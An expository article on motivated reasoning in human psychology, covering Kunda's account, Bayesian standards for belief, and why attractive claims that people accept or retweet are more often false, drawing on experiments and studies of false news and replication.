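# Motivated reasoning: how wanting a claim to be true changes what people believe

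## What motivated reasoning is and how belief should follow evidence

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants by treating evidence unevenly. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that people who have settled on an opinion, sometimes merely because it pleases them, overlook the examples against it or dismiss them with some fine distinction. Social psychologists were studying the subject by the 1950s, and researchers have since looked for the effect in how people judge evidence on capital punishment, gun control, climate change, veganism and video games.

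Suppose a woman has a blood test for a serious disease. If the result is clear, she accepts it. If it is bad, she reads about laboratory errors and asks for a second test, and when that one comes back clear, she believes it over the first. Each step is defensible, since tests can be wrong. But clear results can be wrong too, and she would never have repeated the test after getting one. Her mistakes will therefore tend to favor what she wants to believe.

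### Kunda's account and its limit

Most later research on motivated reasoning starts from the account that the social psychologist Ziva Kunda gave in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". She argued that such a wish influences belief through ordinary thinking, by affecting which memories and rules of inference people call up, and so how they judge the evidence.

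Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion. The woman with the blood test has a directional goal, while the technician who runs her sample and has never met her presumably has only an accuracy goal.

Accuracy goals often reduce bias. In a simulated murder trial that Philip Tetlock ran in 1983, participants who expected to have to justify their verdict gave less undue weight to the evidence they saw first, but only if they were told this before seeing any evidence. People can also have accuracy and directional goals at the same time. In a 1976 experiment, people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them, and liked them better than the other two. Kunda attributed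 the attention to an accuracy goal and the liking to a directional goal. She also suspected that wanting to be right could worsen the bias of someone who wants a particular answer, because more thinking produces more justifications, but nobody had seriously tested this as of 1990.

In her account, people can believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the unwelcome conclusion if they can't construct one. When they do construct one, they feel objective because they don't notice that they searched only part of what they know.

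An experiment by Klein and Kunda shows both the bias and its limit. Participants watched a man answer a sample of history questions and get every one right. Some expected him to be their partner in a trivia game, and others their opponent. The future partners rated him as better at history than the future opponents did. But the opponents still rated him above average, since they could hardly ignore a perfect score. They discounted the score instead, by judging that the average student was good at this sort of quiz and that luck mattered more in it.

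The experiment also avoids an objection that critics raised in the 1970s, that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could come from prior beliefs, with no wish involved. The objection applies, for example, to two studies from the 1980s in which experimenters tested people for an enzyme deficiency that did not exist. Those told they had it rated the deficiency as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than those told they did not. The first group's response resembles that of the woman with her blood test, but as Kunda conceded, people with good grounds to think themselves healthy also have some grounds to doubt a test that finds them ill. In the trivia game, the experimenters assigned the roles at random, so learning that a man would be one's opponent gave no information about how much history he knew.

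Other findings fit the limit more loosely. In Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 study, the experimenters induced people to describe a dull task as very enjoyable and exciting. Those people later rated it only 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5, so their opinion had moved towards what they had said, but not all the way. In a 1988 study, men who expected to date a woman liked her no more than men who expected a brief meeting, when they knew only her taste in food, colours and the like. Kunda took this to mean that the men had too little information to build a favourable case. That explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the fact and rests on a single null result.

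Practical consequences also limit how far wishes can shape beliefs. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, point out that some faith in their athletic ability may keep people training, but believing they are great athletes is of little use if their first race will prove them wrong. By the same logic, wishes should influence beliefs most when experience never tests those beliefs.

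### How far evidence should move a belief

To call someone's handling of evidence uneven, one needs a standard for even handling. The usual one is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory. In its odds form it reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the new evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are the odds one should give the claim after seeing the evidence.

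In an example from the legal scholar Dan Kahan's *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016), Daphne starts with odds of 0.5 to 1, a probability of 33%, that humans are the main cause of global warming. She then reads a study whose results are three times as probable if humans are the main cause as if they are not. Her odds rise to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%, so she now thinks humans are probably the main cause. A reader who started at 0.01 to 1 and gave the study the same weight would go from about 1% to about 3%, and would remain unconvinced despite having weighed the study correctly.

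Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, give a reason to follow this rule that rests on accuracy alone. Suppose a person who gives a claim probability *p* receives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if it turns out true and *p*² if it turns out false. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that people whose probabilities break the laws of probability receive a larger penalty than they need to. The same penalty can also be used to measure how wishful thinking reduces accuracy. If Daphne's evidence supports 60% and she says 60%, her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she says 90% because she wants the claim to be true, her expected penalty rises to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

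How much someone would like a claim to be true is normally no evidence for it. The woman with the blood test would want to be healthy about equally whether she is healthy or ill. If we treat her wish as one more observation, its likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and multiplying the prior odds by it leaves them almost unchanged.

How much someone wants an outcome can sometimes be evidence of how likely it is. Hahn and Harris note that extremely good and extremely bad events are rarer than middling ones, so someone with little other evidence can reasonably treat the size of a prize as a reason to think it unlikely. Wanting an outcome can also help bring it about, as when a student who badly wants to pass an exam studies harder. In both cases, the inference rests on an ordinary fact about the world, and a stranger with no stake in the outcome could draw it just as well.

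Wishes and fears have a proper place in deciding what to *do*. A doctor who reads mammograms may send a patient for further examination on fairly weak signs of cancer, because a missed cancer is worse than a needless examination. That difference lowers the threshold for acting but doesn't change the probability of cancer. Similarly, the woman with the bad result may be quite right to want a second test before she agrees to surgery, but she would be wrong to think the disease less likely because she dreads it.

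### Neighbouring terms

Kahan points out that Bayes' rule specifies how to use a likelihood ratio but does not specify how to arrive at one. Someone who wants the truth has to weigh evidence by criteria that do not depend on what they already believe or hope. In motivated reasoning, a person's goal determines how much weight they give the evidence, whereas in *confirmation bias* their existing belief does, whether or not they like that belief. A man who is convinced that he has heart disease, and is terrified of it, may count every twinge as a symptom, even though he badly wants to be wrong. The number puzzle that Peter Wason used to introduce the idea in 1960 gave people no particular answer to wish for. In everyday cases the two are hard to tell apart, because people often want their beliefs to be true, and that wish may have produced the belief.

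*Wishful thinking* means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it to happen, or less likely because one fears it. A standard example is the football supporter who gives their weak team a 70% chance of winning on Saturday. The term describes the resulting estimate, and motivated reasoning is one way of reaching it. For example, the supporter might dwell on last month's win and blame three defeats on bad refereeing. Motivated reasoning also affects beliefs that aren't forecasts, such as those about the past, science or somebody's character.

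*Self-deception* is a narrower idea, and philosophers disagree about almost everything in it. At a minimum, a person holds a false belief against the evidence because of some motive or emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of Allison, who believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties although most of what she has seen suggests otherwise. Some philosophers hold that Allison must at some level know the truth and intend to hide it from herself. Others, most prominently Alfred Mele, think her desire can skew her reading of the evidence without any such intention. Mele's conditions for self-deception require the belief to be false, but motivated reasoning can lead to a true one. The woman who repeats only bad test results may be healthy, even though her reasoning was lopsided.

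Lying, on the traditional definition set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is telling another person something the speaker believes to be false, with the intention that they believe it. A leader who mistakenly believes that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and announces it has not lied, though he may have reasoned very badly in reaching that belief. May's *Confessions of a Motivated Reasoner* draws a similar distinction in science, between researchers who commit fraud and the larger number who run small studies or report results selectively. Asking only whether the second group is honest misses most of the problem, because they sincerely think, at least at the time, that their choices are justified.

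### What is still in dispute

Researchers disagree about what the term covers. Some political scientists have claimed that all reasoning is motivated, since a wish to be accurate is a motive too. More often, researchers use the term as Hutmacher and colleagues do, for cases where a directional goal is strong and outweighs the wish to be accurate. Hutmacher and colleagues also treat the two goals as separate, so a person can hold both strongly. Other researchers place them at opposite ends of one scale, where caring more about reaching a particular answer means caring less about reaching the right one. The experiment with the expected dates is more consistent with separate goals.

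Researchers disagree about whether motivated reasoning must involve a person's self-image. Kunda's definition includes any wish, so when a coffee drinker hears that coffee is unhealthy, the threat to a daily pleasure is enough to set it off. Christopher Carpenter argued in 2019 that the pleasure matters only because *being a coffee drinker* is part of how the person sees themselves, and that people defend an attitude harder the more central it is to their identity. Hutmacher and colleagues find this a natural way to predict how strong the bias will be, but they want to see it tested. In experiments that count against Carpenter's view, people who learned by trial and error in abstract tasks unrelated to the self still showed something like a preference for welcome information. It is not known whether the same mechanism operates in those tasks and in arguments about politics. Carpenter's view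 also risks becoming untestable, because if any habit a person enjoys counts as part of their identity, no experiment could find a wish outside it.

It is also unclear whether motivation has any special effect once reasoning has begun. Kunda raised the possibility that a wish only leads people to ask a slanted question, such as "Is my date nice?", and that they then look for instances that fit the question, as people ordinarily do. In that case, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias would work in mostly the same way but differ in where the question came from. Simon and Read, in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, go further and explain both, along with several other biases, by a single process that makes a person's beliefs, feelings and goals more coherent with one another. The two terms would still be useful for distinguishing causes, since removing the wish should help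 against motivated reasoning but do little for the man with the imagined heart disease.

The last dispute is about the standard itself. Hutmacher and colleagues describe two positions. The first is that a person whose outlook rests on experience and argument may reasonably look harder for flaws in evidence that contradicts it. The second is that a study's quality is fixed, so everyone should rate it the same whatever it found. Experiments can show which position people follow, but they can't settle which one is right. Cusimano and Lombrozo report in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* that people vary in how far they accept that belief should rest on evidence alone, and that they sometimes approve of motivated thinking.

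## Why the attractive claims we come to accept are more often false

The woman with the blood test rechecks only bad results, so the errors she misses tend to be in the good news she believes. Similar reasoning supports the more general thesis that, among the claims people accept or pass on, attractive ones are false more often than dull ones. Even if hopeful claims about new medicines were true exactly as often as dull ones overall, the hopeful claims that people believe could still be false more often. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a pattern among surviving cases that comes from how they were selected. The thesis depends on a condition that sometimes fails.

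A claim can be attractive in two ways. It is *desired* if people want it to be true, like the news that a relative's tumour is harmless. It is *engaging* if people enjoy hearing and retelling it, like a rumour that a tiger has escaped into the suburbs. Residents don't want the tiger rumour to be true, and the news about the tumour would bore most strangers. Some claims are both desired and engaging, such as a report of a cheap cure for cancer. Wanting a claim to be true mainly affects whether people believe it, while finding it engaging mainly affects whether they repeat it, which they can do without believing it.

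### How a lower bar lets in false claims

Suppose people hear 1,000 neutral claims and 1,000 desired ones, and 30% of each are true. They accept 80% of the true neutral claims and 10% of the false ones. That gives them 240 true beliefs and 70 false ones, so 23% of the neutral claims they accept are false. They demand less evidence for desired claims, so they accept 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. That gives them 270 true beliefs and 210 false ones, so 44% of the desired claims they accept are false.

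These numbers are invented, but experiments support the assumption that people require less evidence for claims they like. The lower standard led people to accept 30 true claims they would otherwise have missed, but also 140 false ones, so 82% of the extra claims were false.

The general rule has the same form as Bayes' rule:

**false-to-true odds among accepted claims = false-to-true odds among all claims × (acceptance rate of false claims ÷ acceptance rate of true claims)**

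If desired and neutral claims are true equally often, the desired claims we accept are more often false than the neutral ones only when desire raises the acceptance of false claims by a larger factor than the acceptance of true ones. In the example, the acceptance of false claims tripled, while that of true claims rose by only an eighth. Had both risen by a fifth, to 12% and 96%, people would have accepted more claims of both kinds, 84 false and 288 true, but the false share would have stayed at 23%.

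Attraction plausibly increases true and false beliefs by the same factor when it affects only how much people hear. Someone who loves dogs may read twice as many articles about dogs as about tax law and end up with twice as many beliefs about dogs, without judging claims about dogs any less carefully.

Lowering the bar for evidence is different because it raises the share of accepted claims that are false. Suppose people accept a claim whenever its evidence looks strong enough, and claims with stronger-looking evidence are more often true. When the bar drops, people also accept claims whose evidence previously looked too weak, and these are more often false than the claims they had already accepted. The only exception is someone who can't tell good evidence from bad at all. They would accept true and false claims at the same rate wherever they set the bar, so 70% of their beliefs would be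 false either way.

The thesis can also fail because desired claims are true more often to begin with. If 60% of them were true, people applying the lowered bar would accept 540 true claims and 120 false ones, so only 18% of the accepted claims would be false. At these acceptance rates, desired beliefs are more reliable than neutral ones once more than about 53% of desired claims are true. This must happen fairly often. Most flights land safely, so someone who readily believes that their daughter's plane has landed safely will seldom be wrong.

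| 1,000 claims of each kind | True to begin with | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 30% | 240 | 70 | 23% |
| Desired, lower bar | 30% | 270 | 210 | 44% |
| Desired, both rates up by a fifth | 30% | 288 | 84 | 23% |
| Desired, lower bar | 60% | 540 | 120 | 18% |

The same rule applies to retelling if we replace the acceptance rates with the rates at which people pass on true and false claims. There is also some reason to expect that fewer engaging claims are true to begin with. Someone who invents a story can choose whatever will please the audience, while someone who reports an event is limited to what happened. Surprising claims are also engaging, and a claim that surprises well-informed people usually conflicts with something they had good reason to believe.

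### Why detail improves a story and makes it less likely

Suppose a story has five details, each 80% likely given that the earlier ones are true. The chance that the whole story is true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For the story to be as likely as not, each detail would have to be about 87% likely. Every further detail that could be wrong lowers the probability.

People often judge a claim to be more probable when it includes more detail. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't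 be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*.

Tversky and Kahneman thought people made this error because Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. When they cut the sketch down to "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the descriptions correctly. Asking another group which description they would bet on to win $10 helped less, and 56% still picked the longer one. Of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still rated the longer description as more probable. Practising physicians made the same kind of error about patients' symptoms 91% of the time.

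Nobody in these experiments had any stake in Linda's career, so this isn't motivated reasoning. The effect matters for engaging claims because details that improve a story, such as causes and motives, can also make it seem more likely. In one problem, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by how likely they were. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. The share was 50% when the statement added that he had done it to stop the employee from talking to the police.

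The effect also appeared in forecasts. One group of students gave a 2.2% chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Another group gave a 3.1% chance that a California earthquake would cause such a flood. At a 1982 forecasting congress, where most participants were professional analysts, one group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group gave a 0.47% chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland.

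The main objection is that people may have understood the questions differently from the experimenters. "And" doesn't always mean what it means in logic. A host who invites "friends and colleagues" invites everyone in either group, and someone who reads "bank tellers and active feminists" that way is right to think the phrase covers more women than "bank tellers" does. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig tested this in 1997 by asking students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a description. On average they estimated 132 bank tellers and 337 "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Of the students who judged the version with "and", 30% asked, unprompted, which meaning to use.

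Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to test the objection together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which people estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a single description. In the first, where people also judged one unrelated occupation, they estimated that 25 were bank tellers but 35 were "bank tellers who are feminists". Both men had expected that wording to remove the effect. But a parallel problem about a man named James produced no effect with any wording.

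The second experiment dropped the extra occupation. The effect remained with a plain "and" (30 against 21) but disappeared with the clearer wordings, as Hertwig had predicted. In the third, people first ranked the description among five others, and the effect returned even with one of the clearer wordings (23 against 14). Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about what the results meant. A decade later, Tentori and Crupi (2011) disputed a newer version of the objection about "and" in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*.

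Ambiguity therefore seems to explain part of the effect but not all of it. The earthquake question uses "causing" instead of "and", so the loose reading isn't possible there. The forecasters' question is more open to the objection. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version with a die that had four green faces and two red ones. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up within 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The shorter sequence must turn up whenever the longer one does, but 65% of those who played for real money chose the longer one, whose share of greens was closer to the two-thirds expected from the die.

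People do better when they estimate numbers for both descriptions side by side, because they can then see that one group includes the other. In ordinary life they usually hear only the detailed version.

Detail can sometimes make an account more credible. A witness who describes the street, the car and the driver's green coat may be more believable than one who mentions only a crash, since someone who was there could supply such details. Hearing about the coat can then give us more reason to believe there was a crash. But given everything the witness has said, a crash is still more likely than a crash *and* a driver in a green coat.

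### False news on Twitter

The best-known field evidence on engaging claims comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). It covers about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people. A cascade is an original tweet and its unbroken chain of retweets. Six fact-checking organisations had investigated the claims, and their verdicts agreed 95 to 98% of the time.

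True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, even after the researchers adjusted for the original author's followers, activity and account age. Automated accounts didn't explain the difference, which appeared with or without them.

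The researchers also asked what made the false claims spread. For about 5,000 users, they compared the rumours each user had retweeted with a sample of the tweets that user could have seen in the previous 60 days. The false rumours differed more from those earlier tweets than the true ones did. This fits the thesis for engaging claims, because the more novel rumours among those people passed on tended to be false. Replies to false rumours expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, joy and trust. People rarely hope that something disgusting is true, so the study offers little support for the thesis about desired claims. Vosoughi and colleagues also say they can't show that novelty caused the retweets. Nor does a retweet show that the user believed the claim.

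Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, and they seldom check claims that nobody doubts. To see whether this had skewed the result, the researchers had three students check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and the pattern was nearly the same. But a program for detecting rumours had picked out those cascades, so the study still compares false rumours with true rumours, not with ordinary news.

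People can be more likely to retweet false claims even if most of what they read on Twitter is true. Fake news made up 10% of the tweets linking to news outlets in the five months before the 2016 American election, according to *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*. If 10% of the claims people saw were false, and they were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, about 16% of their retweets would be false. The share may be far lower elsewhere. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, on the 2017 French election, reports only 4,888 shares of links to known fake stories among 60 million tweets, or about one in 12,000, though the list of fake stories may have missed many. Each fake story still got 27 shares on average, compared with 7 for each article debunking one.

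Vosoughi and colleagues wrote that falsehood spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly" than truth, but part of that result has not held up as first described. Large cascades tend to be deep and broad, so the differences in depth and breadth might only reflect size. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared false and true cascades of the same size and found that almost all the differences in structure disappeared. Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* gives the example of a false story and a true story that have each reached 100 people. The two will have spread in much the same pattern, but the false one was more likely to reach that many people.

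Similarly, Juul's *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* explains that in standard epidemic models, a more infectious disease makes large outbreaks more common but doesn't change the pattern of spread in an outbreak of a given size. The reanalysis doesn't undermine the selection argument, because that argument requires only that people pass on false rumours more readily.

A bigger problem is an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, in which Friggeri and colleagues (2014) found that true rumours got more shares each than false ones and that the two hardly differed in depth. Vosoughi and colleagues reply that the sample was small and missed the rise of false news after 2013. But there is a similar hint in their own data, where a larger fraction of true rumours than of false ones started more than 1,000 separate cascades. Perhaps many people post a true story independently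 and each post gets few retweets, while a false story spreads from fewer starting points. The 70% figure describes what happens to a tweet after someone posts it, so it doesn't settle whether people see more copies of a typical false rumour than of a typical true one.

### Findings that fail to replicate

Scientific journals have more formal standards for accepting claims, and researchers can check some published findings by repeating the experiments. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate: 41 from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had an average of 153 more citations than those that succeeded, a gap of about 16 citations a year.

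Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is more interesting. They cite markets in which experts bet on the outcomes of replications before anyone had run them. The experts predicted the failures fairly well, and the papers they doubted most also tended to have more citations. Yet reviewers and editors, who are also experts, had approved those papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that they couldn't test their explanation because they had no data on the papers that journals rejected. Without such data, nobody can work out whether being interesting raised a false finding's chance of acceptance by a larger factor than a true finding's.

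The same gap could arise without any lowering of standards. If surprising hypotheses are true less often, editors who hold every paper to the same bar will publish a higher share of false findings among the surprising ones. To keep the shares equal, they would have to demand stronger evidence for surprising results. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (2022) makes this point and finds no sign that journals demand such evidence. Across about 300,000 statistically significant results, the evidence was slightly weaker in the journals whose papers get the most citations.

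That paper also undermines the finding about citations. It covered 190 psychology studies that other researchers had tried to replicate, 80 of them successfully. The number of citations a study had didn't predict whether it replicated, and the data favoured no relation over a relation by about 13 to 1. In a subset of those studies, findings that raters judged more surprising tended to replicate less often, but the evidence was inconclusive.

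Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that in psychology alone the citation gap is small and not statistically significant. Their largest estimate comes from *Nature* and *Science*, where only eight papers failed to replicate. Citation counts are very uneven, so a few famous papers could account for much of the average difference in a group that small. However, the set of 190 includes projects whose researchers chose what to replicate, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy left such projects out because that choice could distort the comparison. On balance, the link between citations and failure to replicate is weak evidence for the thesis, and may be confined to the most prominent journals.

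Researchers also disagree about whether papers lose citations after failing to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap once the replications came out, and only 12% of the later citations they examined mentioned the failure. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared citations before and after the failure for a larger sample of 228 papers. They estimated an average fall of 14%, from about 24 citations a year to 21, and the fall grew over time. Something other than the failed replications could have caused part of this fall. Even if the failures caused all of it, the papers kept most of their citations.

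### Restoring the normal bar

Someone who believes a claim and also likes it has a reason to ask whether the same evidence would have convinced them if they hadn't cared about the answer. If the people in the first example applied the standard they use for neutral claims to the 480 desired claims they had accepted, they would give up 140 false beliefs and 30 true ones, which would bring the false share back down to 23%.

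They shouldn't reject a claim just because they like it. If they rejected all 480 claims, they would get rid of 210 false beliefs but also lose 270 true ones. Someone who has already judged a claim by the normal standard also shouldn't trust it less for being pleasant, since they have removed the bias and would be adding one in the opposite direction.

An engaging claim can mislead even a reader who demands the right amount of evidence, because other people have already selected it for its appeal. The reader should start with lower prior odds and look for a source that would have reported the answer even if it were dull, such as a court record or a replication. Serra-Garcia gives similar advice in Neuroscience News' *A New Replication Crisis*, asking readers to be cautious with findings that are "interesting and appealing" and researchers to check for replication data before citing them.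 With a detailed story, it helps to judge only the part that matters. Someone deciding whether to buy flood insurance needs to know the chance of a flood from any cause, and a vivid account of one earthquake that might cause a flood is a poor guide to that.

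## How a wish changes the search, the scrutiny and the memory of evidence

People usually lower their standards for a claim they like without deciding to, through smaller choices such as how long to keep looking, which findings to question, how to read an ambiguous one and what to remember. The evidence that people question unwelcome claims more than welcome ones is the most extensive and comes from several decades of experiments. There is less evidence on when people stop looking, and it is older. Experiments on how people interpret ambiguous findings are newer and better controlled, but researchers have mostly found small effects.

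### Stopping when the answer is good

Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that half of them have. The test is right 80% of the time for both ill and healthy people. If everyone takes it once, 500 people get a clear result, but 100 of them are ill, so 20% of the clear results are wrong.

Suppose everyone behaves like the woman with the blood test. They accept a clear result, but if the result is bad, they repeat the test once and believe the second result.

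| Results | Ill people | Healthy people | Actual chance of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, no second test | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Bad, then clear | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Bad, then bad | 320 | 20 | 94% |

This time 660 people conclude that they are healthy, and 180 of them are ill, so 27% of the "healthy" verdicts are wrong. The total number of mistakes is still 200, but 180 are now ill people falsely reassured and only 20 are healthy people falsely alarmed, instead of 100 of each with a single test. If people took up to five tests and stopped at the first healthy result, 40% of the "healthy" verdicts would be wrong.

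These figures hold only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. If something unusual in a person's blood causes the same error every time, the share stays at 20% after retesting.

The people in the middle row go wrong by ignoring the bad result and calling themselves healthy, not by retesting. A bad result multiplies the odds of illness by four and a clear one divides them by four, so someone with one of each is back at 50%. Had they counted both results, the second test would have made their beliefs more accurate. It wouldn't have made people more hopeful on average, because the average chance of illness across all 1,000 people in the table would still be 50%. The same is true of any rule for when to stop testing, as long as people give every result its proper weight.

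The stopping rule does matter to anyone who hears only the last result. If the woman tells her husband that the test came back clear, and he knows that she repeats bad results but not whether she repeated this one, he should put her chance of illness at 27%. If she instead treated both results alike, taking a second test whatever the first showed and a third if the two disagreed, only about 10% of her "healthy" verdicts would be wrong.

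In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez ran the best-known experiment on when people stop looking for evidence. They told participants they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes how each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People hoping for green waited longer before they accepted the result.

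The experiment has the same weakness that Kunda conceded in the earlier enzyme studies, because people who felt well had some reason to think that a strip meant to turn green for healthy people was just slow. It is still one of the few experiments that directly measure when people stop looking, since most of the other evidence concerns how hard they look.

### Harder questions for unwelcome claims

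In 1991 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich wrote that people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they dislike. They can usually find something in favour of the first kind of claim and something wrong with the evidence for the second. Either standard can be reasonable. American courts demand more proof in criminal trials than in civil ones, which is how one jury could acquit O. J. Simpson and another find him liable on much the same evidence. The bias arises when people choose the standard according to what they want to be true.

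Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested this with a puzzle that only about 20% of people usually solve. In the original version, four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. People have to test the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on its back. They need to turn over the E and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number could break the rule. Most people choose the E but overlook the 7, and offering them money doesn't help.

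Dawson and her colleagues replaced the letters with something their 44 students would care about. A questionnaire classed each student as high or low in "emotional lability" (how strong and changeable their emotions were). The students then tested a rule that everyone of their own type, or everyone of the other type, in a certain study had died early. The overlooked card now represented a person who died late. When the rule concerned their own type, 46% chose the right cards, compared with 10% when it concerned the other type.

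In a second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "All women are bad drivers". The puzzle was solved by 52% of those testing a negative stereotype about their own group, compared with 16% of everyone else. Knowing the stereotype well didn't explain the difference, since only 14% of those testing a positive stereotype about their own group solved it.

A wish can make people reason better, at least about claims they want to reject, but this is still a problem because they don't apply the same skill to claims they like. Suppose there are ten studies on each side of a question, and six on each side have a serious flaw. A reader checks all the studies that oppose her view and finds the six flawed ones. She checks only two of the six flawed studies that support her view, and finds the flaws in both. All eight of her criticisms are correct, but she is left with eight studies for her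 view and four against it.

The two experiments were small, and they don't fully separate wishing from believing. A student who expects a long life already has some reason to doubt a rule that implies otherwise, and a woman who drives well knows a counterexample to the stereotype. Dawson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did better on the puzzle after learning to suspect that the rule was false. The researchers also doubt that the students would have done any better on a later, abstract version, since the students were probably prompted by the thought "this can't be right" rather than by a grasp of the logic.

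In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) asked people to set their feelings aside and judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action fairly. People still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent longer on the opposing arguments, using the time to think of objections, and mostly accepted those they agreed with as they stood.

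Edwards and Smith (1996) already described it as widely accepted that people scrutinise arguments more closely when these conflict with what they already think. This effect is therefore well supported, but it is less clear how much of it comes from wishes. Edwards and Smith were writing about prior beliefs, and in politics people usually want their beliefs to be true, so the two influences are hard to separate.

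Scrutiny also has the limit that Kunda described. In other experiments, Dawson and colleagues found that people who disliked a claim checked all the relevant data, but accepted the claim when the evidence was solid.

### Choosing between explanations

Evidence often supports a claim under one explanation and counts against it under another. If a company's sales fall after it raises prices, the fall may mean that customers are leaving, or that they stocked up beforehand and will soon be back. A shareholder has a reason to prefer the second explanation.

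Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, reproduced this situation with 193 students at Purdue University. They saw two carts, A and B, which represented competing explanations. Each cart held an urn marked X and an urn marked Y. A computer picked X or Y by a die roll and a cart by a coin toss, then drew a ball from that urn. The students saw only the ball's colour and had to give the probability that it came from an X urn.

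In one problem, a ball was equally likely to come from urn X or urn Y, but the contents of the urns depended on which cart they were on. Purple balls made up 70% of X and 25% of Y on Cart A, but 35% of X and 85% of Y on Cart B. A purple ball favoured X if it came from Cart A, and Y if it came from Cart B. Someone who sees a purple ball and considers both carts should put the chance of X at 49%. But some people consider only the cart that better explains the ball. Purple balls are more common on Cart B, so these people would put the chance of X at 29%.

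A wish can affect people who pick one cart much more than people who weigh both. In Qiao's model, it multiplies the odds of the preferred urn by some factor and makes the cart that favours that urn seem to fit better. With a factor of just over 1.7, someone who weighs both carts would raise their probability for the preferred urn from 49% to 62%. Someone who picks one cart would switch from B to A and go from 29% to 83%.

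Qiao used money to make students want the urn to be an X urn. In one block of 27 rounds, students received the same small payment whichever urn the computer picked. In the other block, they received about 13 cents more if it picked an X urn. They could also win about 53 cents in each round, and more accurate answers gave them better odds. The extra payment for an X urn gave no information about which urn had been picked, so prior beliefs can't explain any change it caused.

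The higher pay for X raised the students' stated probability of X by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Qiao used the answers from the equal-pay block to sort students by how they reasoned. Among the 33 who seemed to pick the best-fitting explanation, the increase was 8.4 points. Among the 132 who seemed to weigh both explanations, it was 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The other 28 mostly kept the odds they had before seeing the ball.

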